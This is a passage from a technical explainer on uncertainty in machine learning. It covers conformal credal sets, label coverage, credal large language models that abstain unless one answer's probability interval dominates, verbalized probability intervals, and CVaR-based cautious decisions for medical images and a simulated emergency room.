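The new photograph also has a distance, but it is unknown. If the photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, its distance is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% probability of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is at most 0.20 and the set contains the true distribution. This argument assumes nothing about the network, but it does require enough calibration examples. For an error rate of 5%, the cutoff would be the tenth-smallest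 calibration distance. There are only nine, so the method would have to return the whole triangle. An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration examples to avoid this.

On ChaosNLI, Javanmardi and colleagues tested five ways of scoring the errors, using 500 sentence pairs for calibration and 500 for testing. Averaged over ten random splits, coverage matched or exceeded the targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. On CIFAR-10, they used a network trained on ordinary labels and needed the human votes only for calibration and testing.

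### An average over inputs

The guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each input. If 80% of the photographs are easy and 20% are hard, a method could reach 90% coverage by covering all the easy ones and half the hard ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in their own case, not how reliable the test is on average. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2026) note in *CLEAR* that a guarantee for each input is impossible without strong additional assumptions.

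In the example, every photograph gets the same radius of 0.20, whether the network was trained on thousands of similar photographs or none. The radius therefore reflects how good the network is overall and doesn't show which inputs had little similar training data. It does depend on the total amount of training data. In a simulation by Javanmardi and colleagues, the sets shrank considerably as the number of training examples rose from 10 to 100.

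A fixed radius also distorts the entropy difference. With two classes and a radius of 0.1, a prediction of 0.5 becomes an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, with an entropy difference of 0.03 bits. A prediction of 0.9 becomes an interval from 0.8 to 1, with an entropy difference of 0.72 bits. By this score, the confident prediction has about 25 times as much epistemic uncertainty, although the two intervals are equally wide.

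One remedy is to divide each distance by the entropy of the prediction plus a constant, which gives more uncertain predictions a larger radius. This fits ChaosNLI, where the errors varied more for uncertain predictions. But the radius still depends only on the prediction, as the interval width does in decalibration.

A better remedy is to train the network to output a Dirichlet distribution over the possible label distributions. The score is then one minus the relative likelihood of the known distribution under that Dirichlet, so a concentrated Dirichlet gives a small credal set. For three sentence pairs and a coverage target of 80%, the resulting sets filled 6%, 47% and 8% of the triangle, compared with 24%, 33% and 31% when the score was the total variation distance. Javanmardi and colleagues note that such a network is harder to train.

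### When only a few people have voted

Few datasets have many votes per example, and vote shares only estimate an input's true distribution. If the calibration uses them, the guarantee covers a new input's vote shares rather than its true distribution.

With few votes, the sets usually become too large rather than too small. In an extreme example, each photograph has only one vote, and the network perfectly predicts the true distribution, which is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every photograph. The single vote puts the "known" distribution at a corner of the triangle. Its distance from the prediction is 0.4 if the vote is for "cat", 0.7 for "dog" and 0.9 for "fox". With many calibration examples, the threshold for an error rate of 20% is therefore 0.7. The resulting credal set contains the true distribution but is almost useless, because it excludes only distributions that give "fox" more than 0.8.

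Javanmardi and colleagues simulated annotators by drawing 1, 5, 10 or 100 labels per example from known distributions over three to ten classes. The sets contained the true distribution at the target rate of 90% in almost every setting, including with one label per example. In a three-class example with a target of 95%, the set covered the whole triangle of possible distributions with one label per example and 6% of it with 100. The simulated annotators made only random errors, though, and collecting more labels would not remove any bias that real annotators share.

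A formal guarantee for the true distribution needs a limit on the noise. Suppose that replacing the true distribution by the votes changes the distance by less than ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. One can then calibrate with the stricter error rate

(α − δ) / (1 − δ)

and add ε to the threshold. For α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the stricter rate is about 0.16. The difficulty is ε. With two classes and 50 votes per example, it has to be about 0.15 to allow for evenly split cases. With five votes it has to be above 0.5, because all five people agree about 6% of the time even when the true split is even. An interval that extends more than 0.5 in both directions contains at least half of all possible probabilities and often all of them. Javanmardi and colleagues leave the choice of ε and δ as an open problem.

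Other conformal methods also produce credal sets. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) construct families of distributions directly, prove that each family is closed and convex, and extend the method to ambiguous labels. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) defines a credal set using the ordinary conformal label sets at all thresholds. Two inputs can have the same label set at one threshold but different sets at others, so this method can rank inputs by uncertainty more finely than the number of labels at a single threshold can.

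### The smallest label set for a credal set

Someone with a credal set may still want a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate (*label coverage*). Suppose a credal set gives class A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C at most 0.1. If the set contains the true distribution, "A or B" is correct at least 90% of the time for this input. A patient wants this kind of input-specific guarantee, which ordinary conformal prediction can't provide.

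Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, find the smallest label set with this property. They allow the set to be random, so that label k is included with a probability bₖ between 0 and 1. The method minimises the expected number of labels,

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K,

on the condition that, for every distribution p in the credal set,

b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b_Kp_K ≥ 0.9.

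This is a linear program, so only the corners of the credal set need checking. For a set built with the total variation distance, a formula gives the corners. Each is the distribution at the center of the set with the full radius of probability moved from one class to another. This gives up to K(K − 1) corners before the boundary of the probability simplex (a triangle when K = 3) cuts some of them off.

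For the photograph with a predicted distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a radius of 0.20, the hardest corner is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), where "cat" and "dog" together have a probability of only 0.7. Adding "fox" two thirds of the time supplies the 0.2 needed to reach 0.9. The best answer therefore always contains "cat" and "dog" and sometimes "fox", for an average of 2.67 labels. The prediction alone would give "cat or dog", which has a predicted probability of exactly 0.9. E-admissibility would also return "cat or dog", because "fox" is never the most probable class. It is designed to keep the most probable label in the set, whereas label coverage concerns the label that actually occurs.

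Under this method, shrinking the credal set can never enlarge the label set, but it can if one averages the distributions first. In an example from the paper, shrinking the credal set reduced the average number of labels from 2.49 to 2.28 with the new method, but increased it from 2 to 2.23 with averaging.

Because of the randomness, the method can return an empty set even for an obvious cat, which few users would want. If every network in an ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, the method includes "cat" only 91% of the time and otherwise returns an empty set, because that is enough for 90% coverage.

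### Valid, partly valid and unverified sets

Javanmardi and colleagues first simulated 1,000 inputs whose credal sets always contained the true distribution. All 1,000 label sets had at least 90% label coverage. This confirms the mathematics, but they acknowledge that no existing method produces such credal sets in practice.

They then used conformal credal sets, which contain the true distribution for a chosen share of inputs. Each cell gives the share of inputs with at least 90% label coverage, followed by the average number of labels:

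| Target for the credal sets | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ChaosNLI (3 classes) | QualityMRI (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97%, 6.55 | 98%, 2.69 | 100%, 1.80 |
| 80% | 93%, 1.72 | 95%, 2.67 | 100%, 1.80 |
| 70% | 84%, 1.18 | 92%, 2.63 | 100%, 1.80 |

The first number in each cell is always higher than the target, because a credal set that misses the true distribution can still lead to a good label set. But the label sets are disappointingly large. Including every label 90% of the time, without looking at the input, guarantees 90% label coverage with an average of 2.7 labels on ChaosNLI and 1.8 on QualityMRI. The credal sets on these two datasets were so wide that their label sets were barely smaller than this, if at all.

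The fixed radius probably explains the jump on CIFAR-10. If the network is certain of "cat" and the radius is 0.1, "cat" alone has 90% coverage. With a radius of 0.2, any of the other nine classes could have a probability of 0.2, so the method has to include each of them half the time, and the average rises to 5.5 labels. A minority of difficult images can thus enlarge the label sets of the easy ones.

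The third experiment used credal ensembling, which has no guarantee. Here Javanmardi and colleagues raised the required coverage from 0.9 to whatever level made enough calibration examples reach 90% label coverage. The result is a guarantee that at least 90% of new inputs will reach it, whatever the quality of the credal sets. (*CREDO* (2026) also builds a credal set first and calibrates afterwards, for predicting numbers instead of classes.) The last row applies the same calibration to the ensemble's average prediction:

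| | CIFAR-10 | ChaosNLI | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set, no calibration | 52%, 1.09 | 61%, 2.00 | 33%, 1.36 |
| Credal set, calibrated on single labels | 52%, 1.09 | 90%, 2.35 | 77%, 1.81 |
| Credal set, calibrated on votes | 90%, 1.45 | 91%, 2.40 | 94%, 1.93 |
| Average prediction, calibrated on votes | 90%, 1.40 | 91%, 2.39 | 94%, 1.93 |

Without calibration, the label sets on CIFAR-10 contained the correct label 90% of the time on average, but only 52% of the images reached 90% individually. Some of the other images may have fallen just short. For example, if the method includes "cat" 91% of the time and one annotator in 50 disagrees with that label, the label coverage is 89%, which counts as a failure.

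The last two rows give the least support for credal sets. Once the votes are used for calibration, the average prediction does as well as the credal set while using slightly fewer labels. It also needs far fewer labels than the conformal credal sets did on CIFAR-10 (1.40 instead of 6.55), though those sets reached the coverage level for more images. Javanmardi and colleagues conclude that requiring the credal set to be valid first can be needlessly conservative. Someone who only wants label sets should probably calibrate them directly.

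### When the credal set is wrong

If the credal set misses the true distribution, label coverage for that input is no longer guaranteed to reach the target. Since every inclusion probability lies between 0 and 1, coverage can fall below the target by at most the total variation distance from the true distribution to the nearest member of the set. The shortfall is therefore small when the set only just misses the true distribution, but a narrow set around a confident wrong prediction can lose almost all coverage.

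Calibration doesn't protect against this if the new inputs differ from the calibration examples. Javanmardi and colleagues calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on images with added noise. With light noise, 90% of the images still reached 90% label coverage. With the heaviest noise, only 57% did, even though the average number of labels rose from 2.59 to 3.57. The calibrated average prediction also fell to 57%, with 3.30 labels. Without calibration, the credal sets had a small advantage under heavy noise, with 32% of images reaching the target compared with 25% for the average prediction.

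## Language models that answer only when one answer dominates

A large language model is also a classifier. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In August 2026, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin introduced *credal large language models*, which turn these probabilities into intervals and answer only if one answer's interval lies entirely above all the others.

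The intervals come from an ensemble. Training several large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers use *adapters*, small sets of extra weights for a model whose own weights stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's weight matrices. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, this can reduce the number of trained weights from 16 million to 32,000.

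For each model and dataset, the researchers trained five adapters, which took about an hour each on one GPU. They deliberately gave the adapters different sizes and learning rates, had them modify different parts of the model, and trained them on different random resamples of the same questions.

### A multiple-choice example

Suppose five adapters give these (invented) probabilities for a question with four options:

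| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Adapter 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Adapter 3 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Adapter 4 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Adapter 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Lower probability | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Upper probability | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With only the first four adapters, the lowest probability of A is 0.62 and the highest probability of any rival is 0.25, so the system answers A. Adding the fifth adapter lowers A's minimum to 0.38 and raises B's maximum to 0.50. Neither A nor B now dominates the other, but A still dominates C and D, so the system returns "A or B". An ordinary ensemble would average the five predictions, give A a probability of 0.67, and answer A.

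This rule is interval dominance, so the model can abstain even when every adapter gives the same option the highest probability. For example, one adapter might give A 0.40 and the other options 0.20 each, while another gives A 0.50 and B 0.45. Both rank A first, but A's lowest probability (0.40) is below B's highest (0.45), so both options remain.

### Results on multiple choice

The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024, so they are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The multiple-choice questions came from OpenBookQA, which pairs each science question with a supporting fact, and ARC-Challenge, which requires more reasoning. The adapters tested on ARC-Challenge had been trained only on OpenBookQA.

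The table gives percentages for 500 questions per dataset. The last column is for an ordinary ensemble of the same adapters, which averages their predictions and answers the same number of questions, choosing those with the lowest entropy:

| | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy of averaged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, Llama | 83.0 | 97.1 | 95.9 |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 86.4 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
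| OpenBookQA, Qwen | 90.6 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 73.4 | 90.5 | 88.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma | 88.2 | 93.4 | 92.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 89.2 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The credal rule is at most 1.7 points more accurate than averaging, so most of the accuracy comes from having an ensemble. The rule also determines how many questions to answer, and this comparison had to use that number for the averaged ensemble too.

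The sets it returns for the other questions are less impressive. With Llama on ARC-Challenge, they contained an average of 2.9 of the four options and included the correct one 84% of the time. Random sets of that average size would include it 72% of the time.

The researchers also gave the models corrupted supporting facts for OpenBookQA. The share of questions the models answered fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, and their accuracy on the answered questions fell from 96–99% to 89–96%. The models could evidently still answer many of the questions from memory, so a bad fact wasn't always a reason to abstain.

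To test the intervals themselves, the researchers grouped questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval and checked whether each group's accuracy lay within its average interval. It did in 24 of 30 groups, but this is less impressive than it sounds because many of the groups are small and have wide intervals. The most confident group for each model and dataset contains 58% to 88% of the questions, and its accuracy was below the lower bound in four of six cases. The misses were only about one or two percentage points, but all six among the 30 groups were toward overconfidence.

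### Answers in free text

Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In one of the researchers' examples, Llama reads a passage about Diwali and is asked what families make for it; the reference answer is "special holiday meals". Three adapters favour "special" as the first token and two favour "Special". The probability of "special" ranges from 0.03 to 0.94 across the adapters, so neither token dominates, even though the adapters agree on the answer.

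The researchers therefore apply the rule to meanings as well as tokens. The first step is *credal decoding*, which builds possible answers one token at a time. Under each adapter, a partial answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The method drops a partial answer if its highest probability under any adapter is below the lowest probability of some completed answer. Dropping it is safe because adding tokens can never make a sequence more probable. To limit computation, the method follows at most eight partial answers at once, each up to 32 tokens long.

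The search misses some possible answers, and each adapter assigns them some probability. In the Diwali example, the search found nine completed answers, or five ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. The leftover probability was between 0.13 and 0.22, depending on the adapter. Because the meanings of the missing answers are unknown, the method adds the leftover probability to every meaning's upper probability. It also requires the winning meaning's lower probability to be at least as large as the largest leftover probability.

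The method groups answers by meaning, merging two answers to the question only if all five adapters classify them as the same. In the Diwali example, all five wordings formed one group, whose probability ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 before adding the leftover. The group's lower probability of 0.78 was high enough for the system to answer, and its answer was correct.

Ignoring the leftover would make the system answer more often but less accurately. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, the system using Llama would answer 66% of questions instead of 40%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered would fall from 95% to 90%.

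The grouping sometimes goes wrong. With Llama on CoQA, 38% of questions had a group that mixed answers matching the reference with answers that didn't. The researchers inspected 40 of these cases, and most were harmless, such as grouping "Five" with "5". But in seven, the grouping had merged answers that really differed, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens".

### Results on free text

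On CoQA, the system answered 31% to 48% of the questions and was right on 91% to 96% of those. If it had always given its best answer, it would have been right on 74% to 78%. The pattern was similar on TriviaQA when the models had to answer from memory. When the researchers replaced the CoQA passages with wrong ones, the system answered only 4% to 8% of the questions, though most of those answers were wrong.

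The method was much too cautious on TriviaQA questions that came with a passage, answering only 1% to 6% of them even though its best answer was right 76% to 86% of the time. The adapters formatted their answers differently, and on average about 80% of the probability was on answers the search never generated. An abstention can therefore result from an incomplete search, so it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

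The comparison with other methods measures accuracy when each method answers the 80% of questions it is most certain about. *Semantic entropy* samples 16 answers from a single model, groups them by meaning, and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. *Laplace-LoRA* approximates a Bayesian distribution over the weights of one adapter. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the version of semantic entropy that groups answers by whether each implies the other:

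| | Semantic entropy | Laplace-LoRA | Averaged adapters | Credal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Gemma | 77.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| CoQA, Llama | 74.5 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| CoQA, Qwen | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 82.5 |
| TriviaQA with passage, Gemma | 72.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| TriviaQA with passage, Llama | 90.5 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| TriviaQA with passage, Qwen | 79.0 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
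| TriviaQA from memory, Gemma | 75.0 | 75.0 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| TriviaQA from memory, Llama | 81.0 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| TriviaQA from memory, Qwen | 62.0 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |

The credal method beats semantic entropy by up to 19 points and Laplace-LoRA by up to 9.5. But semantic entropy ranks the original model's answers, while the credal method ranks answers from the adapters. The original model had no extra training on these datasets, so part of the credal method's lead over semantic entropy comes from better answers rather than better ranking.

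The averaged adapters are the fairest comparison because they rank the same answers as the credal method. The credal method is ahead in five rows and behind in four, and both average 83.8%. Each row has 250 questions, of which each method answers 200, so a difference of half a point is one question.

### Does the rule have a threshold?

In practice the rule has a threshold of one half, although the researchers present having no threshold to tune as an advantage. If the lowest probability any adapter gives an answer is above 0.5, every adapter gives all the other answers together less than 0.5, so no rival's range can overlap with its own and the system must answer. If the lowest probability is below 0.5, the system can answer only when the rest of the probability is spread over several rivals. That rarely happened. On the free-text questions, the rule made the same decision as a threshold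 of 0.5 on the lowest probability in all but 9 of 2,250 cases.

One half is the right threshold if a wrong answer costs as much as a correct answer is worth. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs κ, and abstaining earns 0. The worst-case expected reward for an answer with lower probability L is

L − κ(1 − L).

This is at least 0 if L is at least κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.5 for κ = 1 and 0.8 for κ = 4. The researchers offer this version for users who know how bad a wrong answer would be. With Llama on CoQA, raising κ from 1 to 4 cut the share of questions answered from 40% to 16% and raised accuracy on the answered questions from 95% to 100%. A medical or legal assistant would probably need a κ well above 1.

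*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic without intervals. It suggests instructing a model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Setting κ to t/(1 − t) makes κ/(1 + κ) equal to t, so this rule differs from the credal one only in using a single confidence instead of a lower probability. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user puts in the prompt, so the user can see the trade-off between errors and abstentions and easily change it.

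The choice of adapters works like a second, hidden setting. For a fixed list of answers, adding an adapter can only widen the intervals. On CoQA questions set aside for development, the share of questions where Llama committed to a first token fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five. With a single adapter, the intervals would have no width and the system would almost always answer. (Commitment on meanings can go up as well as down, because a new adapter also changes which answers the search finds. With Gemma it rose from 45% with two adapters to 54% with three, then fell to 49% with five.)

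The variety of the adapters matters as well as their number. The researchers chose the adapters' sizes and learning rates by hand and didn't train an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed, so it is unclear how much of the interval width comes from these choices. A user can tune an ordinary ensemble's threshold on a few hundred labelled questions, but changing how often the credal rule abstains means training different adapters, unless the user adds a cost κ.

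### Errors that every adapter shares

If all five adapters make the same mistake, the system gives a wrong answer with a narrow interval. This is likely for mistakes that come from the original model, since the adapters all share it.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) divide a language model's avoidable error into two parts. One part shows up as disagreement among the members of an ensemble and is removed by averaging them, while the other stays hidden because the members share it. They measured both parts for public models of different sizes. According to their fitted curves, a model ten times larger has 24% to 37% less disagreement and 42% to 53% less hidden error. Disagreement therefore accounts for more of the avoidable error in larger models, which is encouraging for ensembles of large models.

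Their other main result is that small models that share the first part of their training disagree much less when they separate later. Adapters separate only after the original model has finished training, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that LoRA ensembles are significantly less diverse than separately trained models.

Even models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

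*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a stronger version of this. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A credal rule could keep some of the correct minority answers, because an answer stays in the set whenever one model gives it a probability above one half. But with 15 models that disagree this much, it would often return several answers.

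Agreement among the adapters also doesn't show that a request is safe. The adapters committed to a refusal on 33% to 97% of harmful requests, depending on the model. They committed more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones because safety training had made refusal the one response that all the adapters predicted.

The method is also slow. Multiple-choice questions need one pass through the model per adapter. For free text, credal decoding takes 7 to 12 seconds per CoQA question and comparing meanings takes another 5 to 12, while semantic entropy takes 2 to 3 seconds in total on the same hardware. Adapters also require access to the model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models don't release.

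### Asking a model for its lower and upper probabilities

A user without access to the weights can ask the model for a probability interval. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, prompt a model to give the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one for each possible answer. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, a program prompts the model again.

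One example is the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, which England and Wales co-hosted. As with the two coins, a probability of 0.5 for each country could reflect knowledge that both hosted or ignorance of who did. The width of the interval should distinguish these cases.

Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 mini with a puzzle that required working out a rule for transforming words from examples. More examples reduced both the model's errors and the width of its intervals, while its ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high. They also put some letters in lower case at random, so that several answers were equally acceptable. This raised the ordinary uncertainty but hardly affected the intervals, which is consistent with the width measuring missing knowledge rather than ambiguity.

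The gains on real questions depend on the model. Yang and colleagues used the interval width to separate right answers from wrong ones on three sets of unambiguous questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for a single stated confidence. For GPT-5, the two scores differed by at most about 0.01. Asking the same model for an ordinary probability five times and using the lowest and highest as the interval worked slightly better for GPT-5, but did badly for Gemini on one dataset, with an AUROC of 0.60.

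The models' answers most often matched the option with the highest stated lower probability, which is the Gamma-maximin choice. This shows that the stated intervals fit the models' behaviour, but a model whose answers fit its intervals can still be wrong.

It is also unclear whether the stated intervals are well calibrated. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99% confidence intervals on estimation questions, and the intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time. Adjusting them with conformal prediction raised coverage to 99%. Those intervals were for quantities rather than probabilities, but similar overconfidence would make stated probability intervals too narrow, and a dominance rule based on them would answer too often. The AUROC results can't rule this out, because they depend only on how the intervals rank by width.

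## Guarding against rare, costly errors in medical images and driving

A language model can abstain and leave the question to someone else, but a driverless car or an emergency doctor has to act, so uncertainty can only change which action they take. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, by Löhr and three colleagues, turns a credal set into a cautious probability forecast or a cautious action. It aims to avoid errors that are rare but very harmful, such as sending a patient with sepsis home.

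### The average of the worst losses

A low average loss can mask a few very large losses. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level τ is the average loss over the fraction τ of cases with the largest losses. Suppose ten patients have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 10. The average is 2, but the CVaR at 20% is 8, the average of 6 and 10.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, used this measure to choose investment portfolios. They proved that it equals the smallest value, over all thresholds v, of

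v + (average excess over v) / τ,

where the excess of a loss is the amount by which it exceeds v, or 0 if it doesn't. With v = 6, only the loss of 10 has an excess, which is 4. The average excess is then 0.4, and 6 + 0.4/0.2 = 8. The formula is useful for classifiers because, once v is fixed, each input becomes a separate problem.

In an example from the paper on risk-averse decisions, the true probabilities of two classes are 0.80 and 0.20, the loss is the cross-entropy, and v is 0.5:

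| Forecast | Loss if class 1 occurs | Loss if class 2 occurs | Average loss | Average excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.20) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| (0.61, 0.39) | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The true probabilities give the lowest average loss, but not the lowest excess. Moving probability from class 1 to class 2 reduces the larger of the two losses. It adds no excess for class 1 until the class 1 loss reaches 0.5, at a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Beyond that point, moving more probability adds more excess than it removes.

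The forecast would be the same whether the true probability of class 1 were 0.7 or 0.99. A forecast of 0.39 is therefore a hedge, and it would mislead anyone who took it as an estimate of how often class 2 occurs.

### When the estimate misses the danger

CVaR is also the worst-case average loss when the outcomes' probabilities can change, but none can grow by a factor of more than 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, this allows for a danger being up to ten times as likely as estimated.

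Minimising CVaR doesn't help much if the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a disease has a true probability of 0.2 but the network estimates 0.001. Multiplying the estimate by ten gives only 0.01, and if the estimate is 0, no reweighting can raise it. Minimising CVaR therefore protects against dangers that the estimated distribution already contains. Small probabilities are hard to estimate from scarce data, and the credal set is meant to cover the dangers that the estimate misses.

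### Counting nearby training examples

The paper's credal predictor, CreWare, starts from one trained network. Just before its last layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Images the network treats as similar have nearby embeddings.

For a new image, CreWare finds the 200 nearest training embeddings and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls steeply with distance. A training image at the typical distance between nearest neighbours has a weight of about 0.19, and one twice as far away has a weight of about 0.001. The sum of the weights is the total evidence e, and each class's share of it is the estimated probability of that class.

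The credal set then follows from the relative-likelihood rule, with the evidence in place of counts. It starts from all distributions p whose KL divergence from the estimate p̂ satisfies

KL(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e.

The right-hand side is the radius of the set, so halving the evidence doubles it. CreWare takes the lowest and highest probability of each class within this radius and uses the resulting interval set. Here are the intervals for the probability of sepsis at α = 0.95, for two invented amounts of evidence:

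| Total evidence | Radius | Interval if 10% of the evidence is septic | Interval if none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.087 to 0.114 | 0 to 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.000 to 0.77 | 0 to 0.64 |

The estimate is 0 in both rows of the last column. With many similar patients, the upper probability stays close to 0, but with almost none it rises to 0.64. Decalibration can't distinguish these cases, because its intervals depend only on the network's original probability.

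CreWare needs only one network, so on CIFAR-10 it trained in about a tenth of the time the ensemble methods took. It has to store the training embeddings, but replacing 45,000 of them with 1,000 cluster centres hardly affected how well it recognised unfamiliar images.

### Minimising the worst expected excess

The decision rule chooses the forecast or action with the smallest worst-case expected excess:

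minimise over forecasts p: maximum over q in the credal set of E_q[excess of loss(p, Y) over v].

Here Y is the true class and E_q is the expectation when Y has distribution q. This is Gamma-maximin applied to the excess instead of the whole loss.

A simulated emergency room from the paper shows how it works for actions. The middle columns of the table give the cost of each action for each condition. The last two apply the rule with v = 5 to two patients whose nearby training examples are all healthy, one with evidence of 50 and the other with 0.05:

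| Action | Healthy | Flu | Sepsis | Worst expected excess, evidence 50 | Worst expected excess, evidence 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0.02 | 9.6 |
| Treat for flu | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Intensive care | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The rule sends the first patient home and admits the second to intensive care. A rule that followed the estimate of no sepsis would send both home.

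The rule's caution depends on α, which determines how many distributions count as plausible, and τ, which determines how much of the tail matters. At α = 1 the set shrinks to the estimate, giving the ordinary CVaR forecast. At τ = 1 the threshold no longer matters, and the rule minimises the worst average loss, which for cross-entropy means choosing the highest-entropy distribution in the set. If both are 1, the result is the estimate itself. As τ approaches 0, the rule guards against the worst outcome that any distribution in the set allows, however unlikely. As α approaches 0, every distribution becomes plausible, and with cross-entropy the forecast becomes uniform.

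The threshold v is the same for all inputs, and fitting it is circular because v determines the forecasts and the forecasts determine where the tail begins. The researchers therefore try 100 values of v on held-out data. For each value, they make all the forecasts and calculate v plus the average excess loss divided by τ. They keep the value that gives the lowest result. About a fraction τ of the held-out losses should then exceed v. In the image experiments, the held-out images are clean ones from the training source, so the credal sets can adapt to corrupted images but v can't.

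### Results in the simulated emergency room

The simulation is hard because a quarter of the septic patients look almost healthy and another 15% have unusual symptoms, with only about six such cases in the training data. With an ordinary network that minimised the expected cost, the average cost of the worst 10% of decisions was 10.2. CreWare reduced this to 6.7 but raised the average cost over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97.

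Admitting everyone to intensive care would guarantee a tail cost of 8. Applying the same rule to the network's own probabilities, or to the credal wrapper's sets, admitted nearly everyone, at about three times the average cost. This is likely because softmax never gives sepsis a probability of exactly 0. If the threshold is close to 8, the cost of admission exceeds it by almost nothing, so even a tiny probability of sepsis justifies admission.

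CreWare's advantage depended on scarce data. When the training data had 30 of the unusual septic cases instead of six, the ordinary network's tail cost fell to 7.4, and the credal wrapper with the same rule did slightly better than CreWare (6.36 against 6.49). When the training data had none of these cases, CreWare's tail cost was still only 6.9. However, the simulation suits a distance-based method because it places the unusual septic patients far from everyone else.

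### Corrupted microscope images

The image experiments use two datasets from *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a collection of images shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. BloodMNIST has 17,092 images of eight types of normal blood cell. PathMNIST has 107,180 images of nine types of colon tissue, and its training and test images come from different clinical centres. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) provides corrupted test images at five levels of severity, with problems such as blur, changes in brightness, stain deposits and air bubbles.

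CreWare's sets widened substantially as corruption reduced accuracy on BloodMNIST, while those from decalibration, relative-likelihood ensembles, the credal wrapper and CreDRO barely grew. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. These results are averages over all images at each level of corruption, so they don't show that the widest intervals were on the images the network got wrong.

On PathMNIST, the researchers tested the whole CreWare method at tail levels from 1% to 20%. They compared it with the credal wrapper under the same decision rule and with two methods that train a single network on its largest losses. CreWare's CVaR matched or was lower than every competitor's at every tail level and corruption severity, and its lead grew with the corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on clean and lightly corrupted images but lower on heavily corrupted ones, so its caution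 reduced average loss only when the network was unreliable.

The choice of loss accounts for part of this lead. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and a network that gives the correct tissue a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. A forecast that gives all nine tissues the same probability has a loss of 2.2 on every image, and therefore a CVaR of 2.2 at every level. A low CVaR is only impressive together with a low average loss, which the uniform forecast doesn't have. With the Brier score, which can't exceed 2, the gap between the methods grew much less as the corruption increased.

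### A short route through a hazard

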